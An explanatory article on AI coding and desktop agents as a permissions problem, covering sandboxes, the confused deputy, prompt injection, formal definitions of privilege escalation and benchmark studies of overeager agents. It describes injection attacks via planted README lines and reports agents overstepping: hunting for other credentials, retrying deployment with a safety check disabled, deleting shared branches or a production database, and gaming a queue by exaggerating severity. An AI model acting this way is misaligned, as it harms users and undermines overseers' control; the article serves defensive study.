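# Agent security as a permissions problem: privilege escalation and social engineering of AI coding and desktop agents

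## What coding and desktop agents are allowed to do on a computer

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a shell (where people type commands to a computer), a file editor or a web browser. Coding agents write, test and repair software. Desktop agents operate a computer through the same screens and buttons a person uses. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two widely used products, now do both.

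An agent that goes wrong can do more harm than a chatbot that gives a bad answer, because it can delete a folder, send a file to a stranger or install a program with the permissions of the person who started it. Anyone who can persuade the agent can therefore use those permissions. Security engineers had names for this problem decades before language models existed, and much of the current work on agents applies their ideas.

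The model usually runs in its maker's data centre and produces only text, so it cannot act on the computer by itself. It acts through the harness, the ordinary software that runs the model's tool calls and enforces permissions. A tool call is a request for the harness to perform one action, such as reading a file or running a command. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen describes how this works in Codex. A program on the developer's laptop manages the developer's conversation with a model in the cloud, and the model may use the harness to run tests, edit a file or create a branch of the code.

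### One session, step by step

Suppose a developer has just downloaded a repository (the folder that holds a software project and its history) that she has never worked on. She opens a terminal in the folder, starts a coding agent and types one sentence asking it to get the tests running.

The harness first assembles the model's input, which includes standing instructions from the agent's maker, a description of each available tool, the developer's message, and usually any instruction file in the folder (a text file, such as AGENTS.md, that gives agents standing guidance for that folder or project). The model replies with a tool call, most likely to list the files and open the README, the project's introductory document. The harness carries out the call, adds the results to the conversation, and sends the full conversation back to the model. This loop repeats until the model replies without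 a tool call.

Within a few turns, the model has read the README, which lists a dozen packages the project depends on, and it sends the harness a request to install them. This is its first request to do more than read. Depending on the settings, the harness runs the installer immediately, asks the developer first, or has a second model decide. The installer downloads code by people the developer has never heard of and, with many package systems, runs some of it during installation. The agent then runs the tests, and half of them fail. It reads the error messages, changes a configuration file, and runs the tests again. After ten minutes they pass, and the agent writes a short summary.

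Most sessions are as routine as this one. Each command in it ran as a normal process under the developer's account, and the operating system could not detect that a model had written it. Codex by default runs with a real user's permissions, "meaning it can do everything the user can do," as Wiesen puts it.

An agent with all of a programmer's permissions can open her other projects and private documents as well as the repository. It can read the credentials that her tools store on disk to save her from retyping passwords, including the keys that log her in to remote servers and the tokens for her company's cloud account. It can reach the internet and often an internal company network that outsiders cannot see. It can also start other programs, including the one that publishes code to her colleagues. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project,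 a non-profit that writes security guidance, recommends blocking agents' access to credential stores, server keys and cloud configurations. It rates the damage from a takeover of an agent with full developer permissions as equal to the loss of the whole workstation.

Products limit this authority before the session starts. According to Wiesen, Codex's default lets the agent read files almost anywhere, write only inside the project folder (the "workspace") and use no network. A process that can read a secret key but can't send it anywhere does limited harm, so much of the protection depends on blocking network access. In the example session, though, installing the packages requires the network, so the developer will get a request to allow access within the first few minutes.

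### Agents that use the screen

A desktop agent gets its authority from a different source. 虎嗅网's *洗个澡功夫，Codex 替我跟售后把退款要了回来* (2026) retells a story about the OpenAI engineer Jason Liu, who wanted a refund for a stolen parcel. The shop's support chat estimated a 25-minute wait, so Liu told Codex to check the chat window every five minutes, switch to every minute once a person joined, and try to get the money back. He then took a shower, and Codex had obtained the refund by the time he returned.

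Codex read the screen and typed, so nobody had to write code for this or connect the agent to the shop's systems. As far as the shop could tell, the customer was typing. File permissions hardly mattered, because the agent used a conversation already open in the customer's name.

Codex has three ways to operate programs and websites, which 虎嗅网 ranks by how much authority each one carries. "Computer use" reads the screen and operates any graphical program, and it can also operate the user's phone through screen mirroring. It is the slowest and broadest of the three, and OpenAI advises users to open only the application the task needs and to stay present when money or private data is involved. A Chrome plugin works inside the user's own browser with its saved logins, so the agent can read Gmail or a company's internal pages without signing in again. A separate browser inside the Codex application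 has none of those logins, so it is suited to testing web pages but not to reading mail.

According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), Claude Code can control a browser with the user's authenticated sessions, connect to outside services under the user's identity, and schedule its own future work. A login normally proves that a particular person is present, but once an agent works inside the logged-in session, the login proves only that the person was there earlier.

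### Why a stranger's text can act as an instruction

In the refund story, the agent had to read whatever the shop's side wrote. In the repository session, it had to read the README, the instruction file and the error messages. The developer contributed one sentence to that conversation, and other people wrote nearly all the rest.

A language model takes in all of this as one sequence of text. The harness can label parts of it, such as the user's request or a tool's output, and the model's maker can train the model to give them different weight. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes training models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones. This training gives good models a strong tendency to make the distinction, but doesn't guarantee that they will. A programmer can send an ordinary database a command and a customer's name through separate channels, so that the database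 never executes the name, whatever the customer typed, but a language model has no such second channel.

Prompt injection is the planting of instructions in content an agent reads, by someone other than the agent's user. OpenAI classes it as social engineering, comparable to a phishing email aimed at a person. It says the problem grew because early AI products held a conversation between one person and one model, while current ones bring in material from many sources, including the internet. For coding agents, OWASP lists sources such as bug reports, comments on proposed changes, READMEs, release notes, error messages, web pages and the replies of connected tools. OWASP warns separately about instruction files, because agents read them at the start of every session and anyone who can alter one can keep steering the agent long afterwards.

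An agent that ignored every instruction in a file would avoid malicious ones, but it couldn't do what the developer asked, which was to follow the README's directions to install certain packages and run a certain command. A malicious line in the same file may have the same grammar and tone as those directions. The agent has to infer from her one-sentence request which instructions she would want it to follow.

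### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy named this kind of failure in a short 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*. The paper describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory.

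Customers could also name a file where the compiler should write optional debugging output. One customer, who had no right to write to the billing file, entered its name. Because the compiler had a licence to write to that file, the operating system let it do so, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had some authority from the operators and some from the customer, but no way to specify which to use for which file. No one had broken in, and the compiler had no bug in the usual sense. A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. With capabilities, the customer would have had to give the compiler a token for the debugging file, and could not have given it one for the billing records because the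 customer never had one.

In the repository session, the agent is the deputy. It acts with the developer's authority, which the stranger who wrote the README does not have. If a line planted in the README leads the agent to read the developer's server keys, the operating system allows it because her account has permission to read them.

A demonstration by the security company Quarkslab is closer still to Hardy's case. Its mock medical assistant had a tool that fetched a patient's history by number, and the tool accepted whatever number the model passed to it. A logged-in patient asked for someone else's record and got it. Quarkslab then added a line to the model's standing instructions, restricting it to the current patient. The direct request now failed, but a document with a planted instruction still extracted the other record. Quarkslab then changed the tool to compare the requested number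 with the identity of the logged-in user, and the injection failed even with the original, weaker instructions. Because this check runs outside the model, it works even when the model is fooled. The assistant ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, so the demonstration doesn't show how often current models would follow such planted instructions.

Quarkslab concludes that the confused deputy is an authorization problem, not an AI problem. That holds for the medical assistant, where the tool can look up whose record is whose, but only partly for a coding agent. The developer is entitled to read her own keys, publish her own code and send her own mail, so a check on her identity always passes, even when the action wasn't her idea. The harness needs another basis for refusing such actions.

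### Least privilege

An agent's permissions can be based on its task. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed principles for designing secure systems, including least privilege, which gives a program only the authority its task needs. They argued that this limits the damage when a program contains an error or a person makes a mistake. Nobody has to foresee the particular mistake, which makes the principle attractive for software whose behaviour nobody can fully predict.

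To get a project's tests running, a coding agent must be able to read and write one folder, run the project's own commands and download packages from a known source. It doesn't need access to the developer's email, other projects or server keys, or permission to publish code. An agent running under the developer's full account has all of these anyway, and an attacker who takes control of the agent could use them. OpenAI similarly advises that a desktop agent researching a holiday should browse logged out if no site requires an account.

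Nobody knows everything an agent will need when a session begins. Wiesen ran into this problem when choosing how to confine Codex on Windows. AppContainer, the system's native mechanism, suits applications whose access needs are known in advance. Codex runs shells, package managers, build tools and whatever else the agent decides it needs along the way, so Wiesen rejected AppContainer as built for a much narrower kind of work. In the example session, the agent learned that it needed a dozen packages only by reading the README. Products therefore start with a rough boundary and let the agent ask to cross it. Each request is a chance for privilege escalation, which means gaining the power to do more than was granted for the task, and the agent may be making the request because of a line a stranger wrote.

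### Permission modes and their defaults in late 2026

Current products offer four arrangements for answering those requests. They differ in permission scope, which is the set of actions an agent may take without asking.

| Arrangement | What happens when the agent proposes an action | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask each time | The harness pauses for a confirmation step, in which a person must approve the action before it runs. | Manual mode | Ask for approval |
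| Allow rules | A saved setting lets every matching action run without a prompt. | Permission rules | Command rules |
| Automated reviewer | A second model approves or blocks the action in place of the user. | Auto mode | Auto-review |
| No checks | The harness runs almost anything the model proposes. | Bypass permissions | Full access |

The columns do not match exactly. In its asking mode, Codex lets the agent work without asking inside a sandbox, an environment enforced by the operating system that limits which files and networks a process can reach. It asks the user only when an action would exceed those limits. Auto-review also checks only these requests, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, and actions inside the sandbox go ahead unreviewed. Claude Code also has an intermediate mode that accepts file edits in the project folder but still asks about most other commands.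 Rules that forbid an action outright apply even in Claude Code's bypass mode, according to Anthropic's documentation.

A sentence in an instruction file telling the agent to leave credentials alone doesn't belong in any of these rows. Soldani treats such sentences as preferences and uses "control" only for what software enforces. He considers confusing the two the most common way people lose control of an agent.

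In March 2026, Claude Code still asked by default before running commands or modifying files (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, 2026). On August 14, an automated reviewer became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). By late November, according to Anthropic, it was the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, in current versions. Organizations using Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law still start in Manual mode. Scripted runs with no person present also start in Manual mode, and the harness blocks any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged the approval in advance.

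By default, OpenAI's Codex runs local commands in a sandbox and asks the user before going outside it. As of September 2026, OpenAI recommended this asking mode for most tasks, and users of its desktop application had to turn on Auto-review or Full access in the settings before either appeared in the menu. Claude Code also has a sandbox, but the user has to turn it on, and Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* specifies that it covers only shell commands, not the agent's file tools or any connected servers. Claude Code's default protection is instead a model that reviews the agent's actions.

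Many users change their permission settings. A week before the new default took effect, Anthropic reported that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had written at least one allow rule for shell commands. It also reported that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

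## How hijacking an agent differs from jailbreaking a model

A jailbreak is a prompt that a user gives a model to make it produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. People often mistakenly use the word for attacks on agents as well. Conversely, Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that he kept seeing people use it to mean jailbreaking. The two attacks differ in whom they harm and who can address them.

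| | Jailbreaking a model | Hijacking an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | Usually the user, who types to the model directly | Usually an outsider, who writes something the agent will read |
| Who is harmed | Mostly third parties, if someone uses what the model produced | The user, her employer, and anyone whose data her account can reach |
| Whose rule the attack breaks | The developer's rule about what the model may produce | The user's decision about what the agent should do for her |
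| What success looks like | Output that the developer trained the model to refuse | An ordinary-looking action that serves the outsider and uses the user's authority |
| Who can fix it | Mainly the model's developer, through training and filters | The developer can make it rarer; the makers of the harness and tools, the user and her employer can limit the damage |

According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the jailbreaker is typically the user, while an indirect injection sits in web pages, emails or documents that the agent retrieves on its own. The categories overlap. *SoK* (2026), a survey of injection attacks, defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by its mechanism, in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or its user. Getting a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor is an injection,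 even though it breaks only the shop's rules. Someone who gets forbidden text out of a bare model, which has no application instructions to override, has jailbroken it.

The attack on Quarkslab's mock medical assistant doesn't fit neatly into either hijacking or jailbreaking. The attacker was the logged-in user, as in a jailbreak, but he was a patient who wanted another patient's record, and the assistant was designed to look up records.

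### Why refusal training does not settle the matter

Refusal training works best on requests that look bad. A model can learn to decline a request for a weapon recipe because it is objectionable in almost any conversation. But most of what a hijacked coding agent does looks like routine work, such as installing a package, running a script or changing a setting. In the repository session, the developer wanted all of those things done.

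For *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He et al., 2026), one author took all 45 injected tasks from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and WASP, and tried to think of an everyday situation in which a real user would ask for the same action. Every task had one. For example, adding an outsider to a software project as an owner is an attack in the benchmark, but a company might do the same for a new technical lead. This was a low bar, because someone with a little imagination can justify almost any single action, and an agent can also judge an action against the user's request. A bank transfer is suspicious if the user only asked for a summary of a web page, even if transfers are usually innocent. But a list of forbidden actions that ignored this context would block many of the user's own requests.

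Siu and colleagues want to judge each action by its context: who gave the command, whether the overall objective is authorised, whether the action serves that objective, and whether information stays within permitted boundaries. In a jailbreak, a genuine user gives the command, but the objective is forbidden. In an indirect injection, the source has no right to command the agent, even if the action would be fine had the user requested it.

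That test is awkward for coding agents. A README's author has no right to command the developer's agent, but the developer wants the agent to follow the README's installation steps. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an earlier paper by the same group (Siu, He and colleagues), has a definition that handles this case better. Under it, an indirect injection occurs only if the agent follows an unauthorised source and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task. Following ordinary installation steps meets the first condition but not the second, so it isn't an injection.

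There is also some evidence that caution about users' requests doesn't automatically carry over to what agents read. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models 212 software tasks, each with a danger either in the user's request or in surrounding material such as repository files and command output. Ten models did worse when the danger was in the surrounding material, while Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly better. The two groups contained different tasks, so some of the gap may come from difficulty rather than misplaced trust.

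Models had the most trouble with unsafe dependencies, the outside packages a project relies on. In one case, Opus 4.8 restored a package version listed in an old project file and confirmed that it worked, but never checked whether it met the project's security requirements. Refusal training didn't help because every step was ordinary engineering.

### Two imaginary agents

An agent can be hijacked even if nobody can jailbreak its model. Suppose an agent runs with full access to a developer's account, and an attacker plants a line in the README telling it to run one more setup script. The agent runs the script, which sends the developer's server keys to the attacker. The model doesn't refuse because it wasn't trained to refuse setup scripts. Siu and colleagues similarly point out that even a perfectly aligned model could treat untrusted content as a command from its user.

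If a model follows every instruction it reads, an injected line will hijack it, but the attacker gets no keys when the agent is working in a disposable copy of the project with no network, credentials or other files. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the general rule that the severity of an injection scales with the authority available to the agent at that moment.

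The gullible agent isn't entirely safe, though. The developer will take the code out of the disposable copy and run it under her own account, including anything harmful that someone persuaded the agent to add. Any agent whose work gets used gives an attacker some route to the person it works for. Confining the agent also does nothing about jailbreaks, since the model would still write a weapon recipe for anyone who asked.

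### A formal definition of privilege escalation

In both cases the damage depends on how much more the agent can do than its task requires. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, turned that comparison into a formal definition in January 2026. An agent commits privilege escalation if, at any point while it handles a request, it takes an action outside the minimal set that the request needs:

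$$\exists\, S_i\ \ \exists\, a \in \mathbb{A}\ \ \exists\, T_a \in \mathcal{T}_i\ \ \exists\, \tau_a \in T_a :\ \tau_a \notin T_q$$

In at least one state, an agent takes an action that is not in the minimal set.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the repository session |
|---|---|---|
| $q$ | The user's request | "Get the tests running" |
| $\mathbb{A}$, $a$ | All the agents in the system, and one of them | A single coding agent |
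| $S_i$ | The state of the system after $i$ steps | For example, just after the agent has read the README |
| $T_a$, $\mathcal{T}_i$ | The actions agent $a$ generates in that state, and the collection of these sets for all agents | The request to install packages |
| $\tau_a$ | One such action with its details, either a tool call or a message to another agent | Installing one named package |
| $T_q$ | The minimal set of actions needed to fulfil $q$ | Reading the README, installing the dozen packages, running the tests, correcting the configuration file and running the tests again |

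Under this definition, reading the developer's server keys is privilege escalation even though the operating system allows it, because the tests don't need the keys. The details of an action also matter. Installing a package from the README's genuine list is in $T_q$, but using the same installer for any other package is not.

Knowing $T_q$ is the hard part. Ji and colleagues call it "oracle-defined", meaning the definition assumes someone who already knows the right answer. Nobody knew it at the start of the repository session, so the definition works better for judging a session afterwards than as a rule a harness could apply. Ji and colleagues' own defence instead uses policies about how information flows between agents and tools.

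The definition is also very strict. Taken literally, it means that an agent that opens one irrelevant file while looking for a bug has escalated its privileges. Ji and colleagues avoid this by assuming that agents don't escalate unless an attacker's input prompts them to. They also assume that the tools come from a trusted source. If one of the dozen required packages is malicious, installing it still belongs to $T_q$, so the definition doesn't count it as escalation even though it puts malware on the developer's laptop.

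### New rights, or old rights in new hands

Privilege escalation covers two situations that call for different defences.

Sometimes the agent gains new rights, as when Codex asks for network access and the developer agrees. The older examples from multi-user computers also involve gaining rights. Someone with an ordinary account exploits a bug to cross a boundary in the system and reach another user's files or become the administrator.

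In the other situation, the agent's rights don't change, but an outsider gets to use them. This is the confused deputy problem again. Ji and colleagues give an example from Android phones, in which an app without permission to see the phone's location gets the location through the system settings app, which has that permission. With a coding agent, the outsider is the person who planted a line in the README. The agent opens the developer's files from the developer's account, so an ordinary operating system permission check allows it.

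One attack can involve both. The planted line might lead the agent to request network access, which the outsider can then use once the agent has it.

The terminology isn't settled. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which describes attacks on AI applications as a series of stages, uses "privilege escalation" for the jailbreak that follows an injection and bypasses the model's safety training. An attacker needs that stage only for actions the model would otherwise refuse, and can skip it when the goal is to get a package installed.

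Agents can also overstep without any attacker. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, separates the set of actions the harness permits, P, from the set the agent's instructions assign, D. A violation is an action that changes something and is in P but not in D. Unlike $T_q$, D comes from a written assignment, so software can check it. Kanchi put pairs of agents on a shared system, gave each its own job, and left each able to interfere with the other's. When the agents competed and a menu listed the interfering action with its payoff, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs. When the menu omitted the action, none of the three models in that experiment interfered, although the tool was still available. Kanchi designed the setting to reward interference, so these figures don't predict how often agents interfere in real work.

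### A permissions problem or a model problem?

Researchers and companies disagree about where the main defence should go. One side wants to limit the model's authority with controls outside it. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues for this in the centre's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). He calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it has no separate channel for instructions. He advises designers to assume that some injections will succeed, and to use ordinary software, which doesn't follow instructions in the text, to limit what the model can then do. He also repeats a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

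This rule works well for an assistant that reads email from strangers, because it rarely needs powerful tools while reading. But a coding agent reads strangers' text all day. Under a strict version of the rule, the agent in the repository session would lose the right to install anything as soon as it opened the README, and it couldn't finish the job. Permissions also can't ensure that an agent chooses well among the actions it is allowed to take. *AC4A* (2026), which presents an access-control system for agents, calls access control "necessary but insufficient" for that reason.

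*The Permission Boundary Myth*, by the security company Zenity, describes an agent that reads a project file containing secrets and later sends its contents to an outside address. The agent had permission to read files and use the network, so conventional security tools log two routine events. Zenity accepts least privilege as a starting point and wants to add "least agency", which also limits what an agent may do on its own, in what order and under what oversight. It proposes continuously monitoring whether the agent's behaviour still fits its task. Zenity sells such monitoring, so it has an interest in finding permissions inadequate. Its example also assumes generous permissions. Under Codex's default, which gives the agent no network access, the agent would fail to send the file's contents out.

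Academic work supports the general point more strongly than Zenity's example does. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, describe a scheduling assistant that may tell others when its user is free, but may not let the reasons she is busy affect what it tells them. The assistant could offer different times for two weeks that have identical free slots, because a busy slot in one of them hides a confidential interview. Every time it offers is free, so neither reply breaks a rule by itself, and the leak shows only when someone compares the two. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will miss every leak of this type.

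The proof is a problem for Zenity too, because following one session closely doesn't supply a second session to compare it with. But the proof covers a narrow class of failures. Of the eight classes Pandey and colleagues examined, a well-equipped monitor could cover seven from a single run, though one of the seven would produce some false alarms. That class includes a labelled secret flowing to an outsider, as in Zenity's example.

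Kanchi found a more everyday gap in two defences that checked whether an agent was acting on its own assigned work. The defences blocked all direct interference with another agent, but neither detected when an agent handling a security incident exaggerated the incident's severity and took the other agent's place in the queue. The agent did this by editing its own record, which it was allowed to do.

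The third camp points to improvements in the models themselves. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that injections succeeded in none of 129 browser test scenarios with Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully". A review of the system card for two later Anthropic models, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reports further improvement.

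This camp's best argument comes from cases that permissions can't cover. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every class of failure that Pandey and colleagues tested, including one that no single-run monitor can catch without false alarms. They conclude that it was safe "because the model behaves, not because a monitor caught anything". In Kanchi's experiments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never interfered in 100 runs of a situation where older models interfered in nine out of ten runs.

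A model's measured resistance to hijacking depends on the attacker. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), further training raised an attacking model's success rate against GPT-5.6-Terra within ten attempts from 6.1% to 45.0%. More capable models also aren't always more resistant. *INFUSE* (2026), which tested mostly older models, found GPT-5 easier to hijack than the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. Limiting an agent's authority can still help when the model is already robust. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), only one of 43 attacks on an undefended GPT-5.6-Terra succeeded, and restricting the agent's capabilities stopped that one, though a single successful attack is too few to rank defences.

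The case for limiting authority first is that the limit holds whichever model the developer uses and however skilled the attacker is. The agent doesn't need her server keys to get the tests running, so she can put the keys out of its reach and lose almost nothing. She can't block package installation without giving up the task, so there she has to rely on the model's judgement and any checks on it.

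## How an agent's helpfulness leads it past what its user meant

A model's judgement can fail even when nobody is attacking it. In March 2026 Anthropic gave four reasons why a coding agent might take a dangerous action:

- The agent is overeager. It understands the user's goal and tries to help, but takes a step the user wouldn't have approved, such as using a credential it happened to find.
- The agent makes an honest mistake about how far an action's effects reach. It may think a shared server is a test server, or that a colleague's branch of the code is its own.
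- An outsider has hijacked the agent through prompt injection.
- The model is misaligned, which here means that it pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not then see this in practice.

An agent can issue the same command for different reasons. If it deletes a colleague's branch, it may have thought the branch was its own, or it may have known whose it was and judged it to be in the way. In both cases, the harness receives only a request to delete a branch. Anthropic aims to block the dangerous action whatever the cause, and it built Claude Code's automated reviewer mainly to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes.

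### Cases from Anthropic's incident log

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user typed "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs running on a computing cluster and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, without knowing whether it belonged to someone else.

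In both cases the user left out a detail and the agent filled it in. Other agents in the log met an obstacle and found a way past it. One got a login error partway through a task and, without asking, searched the computer's settings and configuration files for other access tokens. Another tried to deploy some software, was stopped by a safety check, and tried again with the check turned off. A third prepared to share a script for debugging by posting it on an outside website, although the contents might have been confidential.

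Anthropic finds overeagerness hard to catch because it involves no hostile reasoning and each step looks like sensible problem-solving. An engineer who met the same login error might also look for another way in, but she would usually know which credentials her employer had given her for this job and which were meant for something else. The agent assumed that permission to do the task also allowed it to remove any obstacle.

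These cases illustrate kinds of error, and Anthropic doesn't say how common each kind is. Several research groups have since tried to measure this behaviour.

### What agents do with vague requests

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a harmless request leaves something out. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, contains 69 families of tasks from DevOps (building, releasing and running software), such as deleting old branches, rolling back a release and silencing an alert. The researchers based each family on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documentation of a real tool.

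Within a family, the files, the tools and the correct action stayed the same. Only the wording of the request changed, in three respects:

| What varied | Levels | Clearest or safest version | Vaguest or riskiest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 4 | The request states the action in full. | The request gives little context and hints at a live system, so the agent must judge whether the user wants it to act now. |
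| Target | 4 | The request names one unique object. | A phrase such as "the old one" fits several objects. |
| Blast radius (how far the damage from a mistake could spread) | 2 | The action affects a contained development system. | The action affects a shared or live system, where a mistake reaches other people and nobody can undo it. |

The combinations give 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task, or 2,208 prompts in all. After each run, a program compared the state of the system with its state beforehand and recorded three yes-or-no facts: whether the agent performed the intended action on the right object (*I*), whether it acted on a wrong object (*W*), and whether it did something broader or more destructive than the task needed (*O*). From these come the two main outcomes:

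$$\text{safe success} = I \land \lnot W \land \lnot O \qquad\qquad \text{overstep} = W \lor O$$

If a user asks an agent to delete a branch and the agent runs a command that also deletes another one, the agent has overstepped, even though it did what the user asked.

Ji and colleagues ran five combinations of harness and model in isolated containers, with confirmation steps turned off. Three of the combinations used OpenCode, an open harness that works with models from different companies.

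| Harness and model | Acted | Safe success | Overstepped | Overstepped, as a share of runs with an action | Asked the user a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
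| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |

The paper's headline overstep rate of 55.8–67.8% covers only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the rate was 27.0–46.3%. DeepSeek-v4 had both the most safe successes and the most oversteps because it nearly always acted.

Vagueness about the target caused by far the most harm. Among runs in which the agent acted, 67.9% were safe successes when the request named a unique object. When several objects fitted the description equally well, only 8.6% were safe successes, and in 75.1% the agent changed something it shouldn't have. The run logs show agents inferring a plausible target from the surrounding files and acting on it, as the agent in Anthropic's log did with "cancel my job". Vague intent had a smaller effect, lowering safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4%.

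The possible damage made almost no difference to how often agents acted on a guess. They did so in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared or live ones. A careful employee would want to be surer which object "the old one" meant before deleting it from a live system.

Agents also exceeded the necessary scope more often on the two groups of tasks that control running systems (59.8% and 77.2% of runs) than on the seven groups that mostly change one bounded object, such as a branch or a build folder (14.4–37.6%). Tasks that control running systems go through shared machinery, such as the rules that route traffic or send alerts, so an edit meant for one service can change the behaviour of others. In the 2026 PocketOS case, which Ji and colleagues cite as a motive for the benchmark, an agent reportedly working on a company's test environment deleted the company's production database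 and the backups.

When the agents stopped, they almost never refused outright. Many asked a question, and they asked more often as the target became vaguer. Ji and colleagues suggest that several matching branches give the agent an obvious question to ask, while a dangerous setting doesn't point to any particular missing fact. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's own Codex harness but in only 10.5% inside OpenCode, perhaps because Codex makes asking the user an explicit tool. Vijayvargiya et al. (2026), in *Ambig-SWE*, found that letting models consult the user also improved their performance on vague software tasks by up to 74%, although the models struggled to tell which tasks were vague.

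UnderSpecBench's overall rates are weak evidence about ordinary work because three-quarters of its prompts lack a fully specified target, the models are mostly small, and no person could stop a bad action. The comparisons between wordings are more reliable because only the wording changed. They suggest that a user can remove most of the guesswork by adding a few words to name the exact branch or server.

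### Stating the limits, and choosing the harness

A user can also tell the agent what it may touch. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 76 scenarios in two versions that differed only in whether they stated what the user had authorised. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 never overstepped with the statement, but did so in 17.1% of scenarios without it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, removing the statement raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8%.

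The effect was much smaller in a larger set of scenarios that also varied the files, the distractions and the style of the prompt, where the statement lowered GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points. The statement also requires the user to foresee what could go wrong. In one scenario, the user casually asked for a folder of five files to be tidied, one of which looked like clutter but held the only copy of a live system's credentials. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five. A user who knew enough to protect that file would probably have moved it first.

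The harness made a larger difference. Across 500 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of completed runs inside OpenHands, an open-source harness that tends to stop and ask, and in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code with its permission checks off. But overstepping is not this rare with every model in OpenHands. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a second study by an overlapping team, ran 10,000 harmless tasks on 20 combinations of harness and model. The worst combination was OpenHands with the model GLM-5, which overstepped in 57.2% of runs. The study attributed 56% of the variation in overstepping to the harness, 21% to the model and the rest to how the two combined.

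The two studies count different things. *SNARE* also counted any file the agent added or deleted without being asked, which may have made harnesses that leave stray files behind look worse. It steered its runs towards scenarios that had already caused trouble, so its overall rate of 19.5% does not estimate the rate in everyday use. Both studies support testing a model inside the harness that people will use, but they disagree on which harness is safest.

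Newer models have not improved steadily. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, reports that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks, though the rates were low. By September the trend had reversed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was flagged for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI also tested whether the models would exceed their authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. The test resembles the login error in Anthropic's log, where the agent could either stop or find a way round. OpenAI cautions that a model with no observed failures in its alignment tests may still be unreliable elsewhere.

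A model that is good at resisting manipulation by outsiders can still do more than its user intended. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external benchmark for prompt injection, but still sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions".

### When an outsider supplies the reason

When an agent uses context to fill gaps in a request, anyone who can write part of that context can influence what it does. UnderSpecBench had no attackers, but its agents chose a target from whatever context they found. In the repository session, strangers wrote most of the context. A line planted there can work by passing for a sensible way to carry out the developer's request, without overruling it.

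OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that early injections could be as simple as a command added to a Wikipedia article, which models often obeyed if they hadn't been trained against such attacks. As models became better at ignoring bare commands, attackers borrowed from social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away information or access. OpenAI finds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering more than simple attempts to override the model's instructions.

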